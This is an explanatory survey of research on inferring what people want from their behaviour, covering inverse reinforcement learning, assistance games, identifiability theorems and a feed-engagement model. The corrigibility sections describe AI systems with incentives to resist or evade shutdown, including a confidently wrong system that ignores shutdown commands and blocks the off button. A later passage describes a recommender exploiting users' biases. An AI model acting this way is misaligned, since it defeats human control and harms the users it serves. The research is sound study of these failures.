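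| What the person does | The options they had | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes the robot proposes | The two routes | The first is better than the second |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | This one is about as good as any |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Every possible push | The path that results from this push is better than those from other pushes |
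| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Standing still is better than what the robot was about to do |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Everything else they might have said | Routes that avoid the rug are better on average |
| Leaves a carpet spotless for years | Every state the room could be in | Walking on the carpet is bad |

The carpet example comes from earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues. A robot enters a room where it can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. It has never seen anyone in the room, but people have lived there, and the lack of footprints on the carpet suggests that they walked round it. Shoes lined up by a door are similar evidence, since someone had to make the effort to arrange them.

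Treating an instruction as a choice also helps a robot take it less literally. A robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can infer from the choice of words that the person wants it to go somewhere.

A system can combine different kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This puts stated and revealed preferences on one scale. The viewer who says "ten minutes" and then watches for an hour has made two kinds of choice, and the assistant's conclusion depends on which kind it assumes is more reliable. The method does not determine the β for either kind. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, where a robot could decide what kind of feedback to ask for, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later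 for fine-tuning.

The implicit options are the weak point, because the designer has to guess them. The carpet may be spotless because the room was locked, or because a cleaner hates crumbs and the owner doesn't care. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which guessing the options wrong sometimes made the estimate catastrophically bad.

### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the person acts and a system infers what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws with this approach. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do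 when the pot boils dry.

Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation, each player's action and θ, a description of what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot θ and the robot learns it, without anyone having to program teaching or learning as a goal. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the human as having an incentive to behave informatively.

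Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that doing what one likes best is not always the best way to teach a robot what one wants. A human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to them and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If they make two staples, the robot infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If they make one of each, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

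The human's choice of one of each would mislead a robot that expected them to take what they liked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 different reward functions, and robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. The robots did best when they expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. They learned nothing if they expected random behaviour, and if they expected perfect behaviour, they couldn't tell apart the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

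### Why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show how an assistance game can remove this reason. The robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to the human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

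Suppose the video assistant is deciding whether to block the app, which would be worth either 2 or −2 to the viewer. If the assistant is 60 percent sure that blocking would help, blocking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If it asks first, and the viewer always knows the right answer, it blocks the app only when that helps, so the expected value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

| Assistant's confidence that blocking helps | Block without asking | Ask a viewer who is never wrong | Ask a viewer who is wrong 10% of the time |
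|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.78 |

The game's main theorem is that asking a viewer who is never wrong is always at least as good as acting, because such a viewer vetoes an action only when it would have done harm. If the viewer can make mistakes, the assistant in this example should ask only when the viewer's error rate is lower than the assistant's own chance of being wrong. When the assistant is 95 percent confident, it does better by blocking the app without asking.

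Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a noisily rational human and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty favours waiting. Confidence that the action is good, or bad, counts against it, and so does a human whose decisions have little to do with U. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be a mistake.

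They also warn designers against trying to make a robot safer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Such a robot will wait more often but be less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

In this argument the person keeps control only because they are a good source of information about what they want.

### When the deference runs out

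Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, object that this reason to defer will not last. They argue that a system that keeps learning will eventually have nothing left to learn from the person, and will then have no reason to let the person correct it. The researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A natural reply is that a system that has really learned everything a person wants no longer needs correcting.

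The reply works only if the true answer was among the possibilities the system considered. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, describes an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but unsure what that colour is.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a system that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes that action whatever the human says, even if told to shut down, because it expects to gain either 2 or 54 and its uncertainty about θ doesn't make it doubt the formula. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5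 percent of games, and the resulting losses average 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can win in any game.

Carey proposes programming the system to obey a shutdown command directly, outside its calculations. The human can then average 0.9 per game. But if the faulty system can find a way to act that leaves nobody the chance to press the button, it does so, and the losses return. Carey still prefers a shutdown that depends on one small, verified module to one that depends on a flawless model of what humans want.

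Freedman and Gleave examine the theorem's other assumptions in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022). A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The original game has only one round. With a hundred rounds, a robot told to switch off has a reason to stay on and propose something else, because its next idea might be a good one. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, since a rational human would then say "switch off" only if the robot had nothing useful to offer. Questions also take up the human's time. A household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion would be perfectly corrigible but too tiresome to use, while one that considers the time its questions take will sometimes act without permission.

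Freedman and Gleave still defend a weaker claim. The robots in their examples that break the strict definition usually pause or do something cautious, and rarely take the action the human has just vetoed. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't cover Carey's case, in which the robot is confidently wrong.

Two results narrow the theorem further. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI may not always defer to even a perfectly rational human if it knows something they don't. For example, suppose a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the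 assistant knows which version its code works on.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which averages 1. The user averages 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. Garber and colleagues prove that telling the user more can sometimes make the assistant defer less.

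The objectors are right that a system's uncertainty about what a person wants doesn't guarantee that it will defer to them. Uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask in ordinary cases, where it is unsure and the person can judge. The theorem doesn't cover the cases where people most need an off switch because the system is sure and mistaken.

### An assistant trained on an assistance game

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the robot has to plan while unsure of the person's goal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, games in later work had fewer than twenty possible goals.

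Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The assistant watches and helps by placing or breaking blocks. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. In their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. Working with a simulated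 person, the assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version of PPO.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with assistants trained more like today's commercial ones, using a more realistic simulated person.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
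| Predicts the person's next move and makes it for them | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses with and without help. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When the assistant had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual last step in training chatbots, because they judged that method hard to apply to single moves in the game.

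The experiment is also one of the better tests of noisy rationality, which seems to describe people poorly even in a game with a clear goal and no temptation. To train an assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person, and they tried eight. The one that approximated noisy rationality finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent, and it was the worst of the eight at predicting people's moves. The assistants trained with it, and with another simulated person that sought only reward, were the least helpful. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined planning with imitation of real players, using only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

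The game is also easier than real life because the blueprint fixes what the person wants, and the person never regrets a choice later. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might carry over to chatbots. Messages would be the moves, and a written task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task got done. The researchers expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions, but they have not built it.

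### Learning named values

The reward functions in these systems score blocks or routes, but give little information about why someone prefers one to another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a separate score for each of several named values. A person's reward is the weighted sum of these scores. Suppose one road scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and another scores 1 and 2. Two drivers who agree that the second road is safer can still choose differently. One who puts 70 percent of the weight on speed takes the first road (2.4 against 1.3), and one who puts 80 percent on safety takes the second (1.8 against 1.4).

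The algorithm learns both the scores and the weights from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on a simulated fire crew and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The driving case is hard because the values are correlated. If the fast roads are mostly the safe ones too, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether they care about speed or safety.

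*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, extends this from individuals to groups. They assume that people largely agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. Their algorithm sorts people into clusters with similar weights and learns one policy for each cluster. In a good result, each cluster closely matches its members' comparisons and the clusters are clearly distinct. The tests again used simulated people.

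This second algorithm learns from comparisons alone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider demonstrations risky, because a reward function learned from people's best behaviour may separate the best option from the rest without ranking the rest correctly, and an assistant often has to choose between two imperfect options. But people have to say which of two courses of action they prefer, and which better serves each value, so the algorithm relies more on stated preferences than on what people do. And someone whose weights fit none of the clusters still gets the policy of the cluster the algorithm puts them in.

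## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

An algorithm that infers wants from behaviour can go wrong for three reasons. Several reward functions may predict the same behaviour, even when the behavioural model is correct. The person's degree of rationality may be unknown, in which case the same behaviour fits opposite wants. The designer may also assume a slightly wrong behavioural model. Each problem needs its own remedy, and more data can solve only some of them.

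### Planners and rewards

Suppose a woman smokes a cigarette every morning. She may enjoy it, or she may have been trying to quit for years. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate her reward function R, which gives scores between −1 and 1, from her *planner* p. An observer would need to know both. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Together, p and R explain her policy π if p(R) = π.

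Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, and how the world responds to each action, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Even so, any reward function fits her behaviour under some planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns her actual policy.

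| Reading | Her reward function | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys smoking | Positive for a cigarette | Usually does what she likes best |
| She wants to quit and fails | Negative for a cigarette | Gives in to cravings |
| She is indifferent to everything | 0 for every action | Produces exactly these actions, whatever she wants |
| She wants exactly each act she performs | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score |
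| She wants the opposite and fails every time | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest score |

Most people would consider only the readings on which she enjoys smoking or fails to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate. On one of these, she wants exactly what she does, so she has never made a mistake and even wanted to miss her bus on the days she missed it. On another, she wants the opposite, so everything she has done was a mistake. All five readings predict that she will smoke a cigarette tomorrow morning, but they differ on whether an assistant should buy her cigarettes, hide them or do neither.

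To show how much harm a wrong reading could do, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. *Regret* is the gap between the total reward of the best possible policy and that of the assistant's policy. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose it has to decide whether to buy her cigarettes, and the right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If it buys them and she wants to quit, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 whether or not she wants to quit, so its regret is 1. No policy can guarantee a lower regret than that.

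The bound describes the worst case and doesn't show that the worst case is likely. But an observer can't call it unlikely without some reason to prefer one interpretation of the behaviour to another.

### Why simpler explanations are no better

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The degenerate readings look contrived, so one might expect this rule to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward function. The argument then goes like this:

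1. Any reading that explains the woman's policy also contains it, since applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. So no reading can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate reading, such as "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else".
3. So the degenerate readings are about as simple as an explanation can be.
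4. A sensible reading needs further information about which acts are mistakes, and how serious they are.
5. So a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate readings.

Step 4 is a conjecture, though the evidence for it is good. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a shopper's behaviour would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risky choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

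Suppose the sensible reading is correct, and the woman enjoys smoking and usually does what she enjoys. Reversing both her reward function and her planner would also produce the same behaviour, but she would then hate smoking and usually do what she hates. The two reversals cancel out, and the program is barely longer.

This reversal changes β from 1 to −1 in the formula for noisy rationality. If a cigarette is worth 3 more to her than going without, and β is 1, she smokes on 95 percent of mornings. If it is worth 3 less and β is −1, she also smokes on 95 percent of mornings, because the formula uses only the product of β and the value. Designers of algorithms avoid this result by requiring β to be positive. They are assuming that people tend to do what they want rather than the reverse, which is surely a good assumption, but no record of behaviour could establish it.

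Other measures of simplicity do little better. If running time counts as well as length, the reading that she is indifferent to everything remains simple, since the program only has to run her policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate readings, but it may still allow a mixture in which she is indifferent to everything on weekdays and wants exactly each act she performs at weekends.

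The simplicity result is limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading is the single symbol 0 and every other reading is extremely long. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform operations such as reversing a sign, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A designer can't easily exploit this gap in the argument, because they would have to know which reading is sensible before they could build a language that favours it.

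### What a correct model leaves open

Even when the designer knows how a person's wants turn into actions, more than one reward function can fit the person's behaviour, and Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which ones do. If the person is noisily rational, two kinds of change to the reward function do not affect their behaviour.

One kind moves reward through time. With γ at 0.9, the video clip that gave a reward of 1 tonight and −2 tomorrow could just as well give 1.9 tonight and −3 tomorrow. The discounted total would still be −0.8, and the viewer would behave the same way.

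The other kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Say a traveller misses one connection in ten. Adding 1 to the reward for catching it and subtracting 9 from the reward for missing it changes the average reward by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the traveller chooses the same trains.

These ambiguities are harmless as long as nothing else changes, because all the remaining reward functions rank every policy in the same order. If the person is perfectly rational, more reward functions fit their behaviour, because it shows only which actions are best. Someone who always picks tea over coffee and cola hasn't shown which of the other two they prefer. A noisily rational person sometimes picks coffee or cola by mistake, and the one they pick more often is the one they prefer.

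This becomes a problem when the assistant uses the reward function somewhere new. If the traveller moves to a line where people miss one connection in five, the change that used to average out now lowers the average by 1. Adding 1,000 and subtracting 9,000 would also have averaged out on the old line, but on the new one it lowers the average by 1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in what actions lead to, however small, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour can rank policies in opposite orders. The same can happen after any change in γ if actions have any consequences.

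An assistant is usually in a new situation in this sense, because its help changes what the person's own actions lead to. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes two ways to handle this. Some methods arbitrarily pick one of the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour and act on it. Others look for the policy that does best on average across all of them, which requires a prior belief about how likely each one is, and the paper shows that the most popular prior is biased.

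### When the model is slightly wrong

Real people do not fit any of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model an algorithm can survive. An algorithm that assumes perfect rationality can survive none. One that assumes noisy rationality does better. If its β is wrong but positive, it gets the scale of the reward function wrong but still ranks every policy correctly. (A wrong β distorts an assistant's confidence after three cups of tea, but these results are for unlimited data.)

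Even if the person isn't noisily rational, the algorithm will still identify the best action in each situation if they take it more often than any other, though it may rank the rest wrongly. The smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet this condition, because she smokes on most mornings, and neither does the viewer who can't stop when autoplay is on. An assistant most needs to infer interests correctly for people like these.

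Errors in γ are more serious. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to a nearly correct reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it might not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means roughly that the two are unrelated.

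Suppose an algorithm assumes a value of γ that differs even slightly from the person's real one. The theorem shows that, in any environment where actions have consequences, the algorithm is not guaranteed to infer a reward function within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This applies to every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same when reward is moved through time, which includes all three standard models.

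Suppose a viewer's γ is 0.9, and one more clip is worth 179 to them tonight but loses them 200 tomorrow. An algorithm assumes γ is 0.91.

| Reward function | Tonight | Tomorrow | Total if γ = 0.9 | Total if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 179 | −200 | −1 | −3 |
| Inferred | 181 | −200 | +1 | −1 |

The viewer's real total is −1, so with β at 1 they close the app 73 percent of the time. The algorithm correctly infers the total from this, but then fits rewards that give −1 when γ is 0.91, such as those in the second row. With the viewer's real γ, those rewards favour watching. The two errors cancel if the assistant keeps using 0.91 in the same situation, but they cause harm when someone corrects γ or when the assistant uses the inferred rewards elsewhere.

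The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel out. If the error in γ were only 0.001, the rewards would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect, and for small enough errors the rewards needed become hard to believe. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that considering only likely reward functions may avoid some of the results, provided the true one is among them. But published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a designer's error in γ may well be much larger than 0.01.

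Errors about the effects of actions are just as dangerous. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes them straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. The walker behaves the same under both. But on dry ground, where every step goes straight, they would go right under the first and left under the second. An algorithm that observed the walker on slippery ground but modelled the ground as dry could therefore get the direction wrong. This is a precise version of Hausman's objection that choices depend on beliefs, since the walker's steps depend on what they think each step will do.

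Small errors in the record of behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A person who chooses tea over coffee 51 percent of the time slightly prefers tea, and one who chooses it 49 percent of the time slightly prefers coffee. Confusing the two matters little when the person is almost indifferent. But excluding very small reward functions doesn't prevent these reversals, because a reward function can consist mostly of large amounts that cancel out and don't affect behaviour.

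Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors were smaller when the models were more accurate. Improving the model of the person is therefore probably worthwhile, even if no one has proved how accurate it must be.

### Replies

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how a person's wants lead to actions. A reply can therefore succeed only by adding an assumption about that link. Observing more behaviour may still be useful, but it does not change the result.

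One reply is to observe people in many environments, which works well against the ambiguity that remains under a correct model. If the traveller uses several lines with different rates of missed connections, rewards that cancel out on one line will not cancel out on the others. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments guarantees a reward function that transfers to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains. But observing more environments does not identify the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do everywhere. A woman who hates smoking and always does what she hates will smoke in every country she visits, and so will a woman who likes smoking and always does what she likes.

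Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs that the observer has not learned from behaviour, about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about who is making a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing; a person's moral values matter more than their tastes; and a system should set aside a person's unconscious prejudices.

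This answers the theorem by abandoning its premise, but somebody's judgement now determines what the system concludes. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex. The judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

A simpler assumption is that people make good use of limited time and attention, which researchers call resource rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours this assumption because it allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. An assistant that made this assumption would give more weight to the smoker's long-considered plan to quit than to her reaching for the packet before breakfast. Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful. They say that a bias can look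 like a sensible use of limited thought only relative to some set of conditions, perhaps those in which humans evolved, and that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

What people say about themselves does not settle what they want either, because speaking is also an action and their policy already includes it. If the smoker says every evening that she wishes she could stop, most listeners would believe her, but a planner that makes her do the opposite of what she wants can also make her say the opposite. Her words count as evidence only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say, and her regret counts only if the observer assumes that it reflects her wants better than her smoking does. Both normative assumptions are reasonable, but they are not a complete solution, because people are partly blind to their own biases and their answers about their own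 values can depend on the order of the questions. How much weight regret deserves depends on what one thinks about self-control.

It might also help to know how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confident play, that he will win. These opposite goals both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. But they would also have to know that the part labelled "estimate from the cards" really does that, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

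### Learning how people make mistakes

A designer could have a system learn from examples how people make mistakes, instead of writing it down. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do this without modelling the person at all. They collect recordings of behaviour in many tasks whose reward functions are already known. One neural network summarises the recordings from a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in a given situation. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions across all the tasks. The trained system can then estimate the rewards for a new task from recordings alone.

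With enough data, the method provably makes the best possible use of the behaviour, however irrational. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of irrational behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from extremely poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

The known rewards provide the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing, so this method also avoids the problem in their theorem for the kinds of task in the training data, but such data about people's lives is hard to find. An experimenter who sets someone a game knows what the person is trying to do, but nobody can label a thousand smokers with what they really want unless they have already solved the problem of inferring it. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use, and someone may make different mistakes when playing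 a game than when trying to quit smoking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises the related worry that earlier work on learning people's mistakes assumes their policy stays fixed, when in fact people learn.

Researchers are also trying to measure particular mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, studies the biases that come from limited attention. This work should make models of behaviour more accurate, but deciding that something is a bias rather than a preference still requires a normative assumption.

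Language models may offer an easier source of such assumptions. They learn from text in which people call each other's choices foolish, weak or wise, so a model could reject the reading on which the smoker hates everything she does without anyone writing a rule. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the model would work like a programming language in which the sensible reading has a short description. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the judgements come from the people who wrote the text and not from the smoker's behaviour, but it might still be the most useful of these replies in practice.

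It is difficult to test, however, because all the readings of the smoker predict the same next choice, so a score for predicting choices, like the one Ellis and Huang used, cannot distinguish between them. Schwarzer and colleagues describe robotics research in which large pretrained models supply the rewards, but the task is usually stated in words, so the model judges whether the robot did as asked and does not have to infer what someone wants. A proper test would compare a model's reading of someone's behaviour with an independent judgement of what that person wants. Even then, a high score would show only that the model agrees with the judge, and the person might disagree with both.

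A system that can tell people's mistakes from their wants can also take advantage of the mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos a day for each of 150 users. Each video has five features that match a user's preferences to some degree, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. A recommender that knew everything about the users and tried to get videos watched succeeded 77 percent of the time, but the average reward for users was about −2.4, which means they would have been better off doing something else. One that chose the video each user would most enjoy got its videos watched only 46 percent of the time, but the average reward was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and deduce their values from behaviour. The simulation builds in much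 of this result, because the harmful recommender's goal was to get videos watched. But it does show that an app could exploit the effect of autoplay using the same knowledge an assistant needs to correct for it.

The problem remains even when a system is meant to benefit the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that knows a person's true reward function and can replace their behaviour with behaviour that maximises it. The system gains by doing so if the person is less than fully rational. In the same framework, leaving the person to make their own mistakes also counts as overriding their reward function, because they end up with less reward than they could have had. Armstrong and Mindermann say the main problem is that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

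## When people choose what they later regret

Someone who watches videos until midnight may wish the next morning that they had stopped earlier. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume that such second thoughts are the better guide to what a person wants, and use this assumption to model someone using a feed. They deliberately leave out profit, so the platform in their model aims only to make its users better off. But it can observe only what users do, and it sometimes harms them by giving them more of what they consume. They compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

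### A model with two selves

In the model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a session (p is now a probability, not a planner):

- v is the average value of a clip to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that the reflective self is still interested.
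- W is what the time spent on a clip would be worth to the person away from the app.
- p is the chance that a clip makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, before the reflective self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each of these clips brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self would like to leave, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) clips on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

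expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The first three columns below show what happens as the clips become more moreish. The last column shows what the viewer would gain from sessions of the same length if the clips instead stayed interesting for longer, with p at 0 and a higher q.

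| Moreishness, p | Expected length in clips | Expected utility | Utility if a higher q gave the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

If a platform tried increasingly moreish clips, sessions would grow from 10 clips to 15. Beyond that point, the viewer would expect to be worse off for opening the app and would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero utility.

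The platform cannot foresee this from session lengths. A viewer who averages 14 clips might gain 7 from each visit or only 1, because the same average can come from a high q or a high p. An improvement can also leave session length unchanged. If v rose from 1.5 to 2, the viewer's utility at p = 0 would double to 10, but they would still watch ten clips. An assistant working for the viewer would have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed on the user's behalf would, without further information, have to favour whatever the user engages with most.

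Moreishness is not always bad, since a clip that is hard to stop watching may also be a better clip. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The viewer's utility then peaks at 6 when p = 0.5, compared with 5 when p = 0. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where utility is zero again. A platform that maximised session length would be helping the viewer up to p = 0.5.

Engagement can also be misleading when nobody is acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need to watch a long series of instructional videos if the platform doesn't show them the short one that would have been enough. With p at 0, lowering v to 1.2 and raising q to 0.95 doubles the session to 20 clips but cuts the utility from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can fail to be the best only if it is more moreish, or if it holds people's interest for longer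 but gives them less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does nearly as well as maximising utility.

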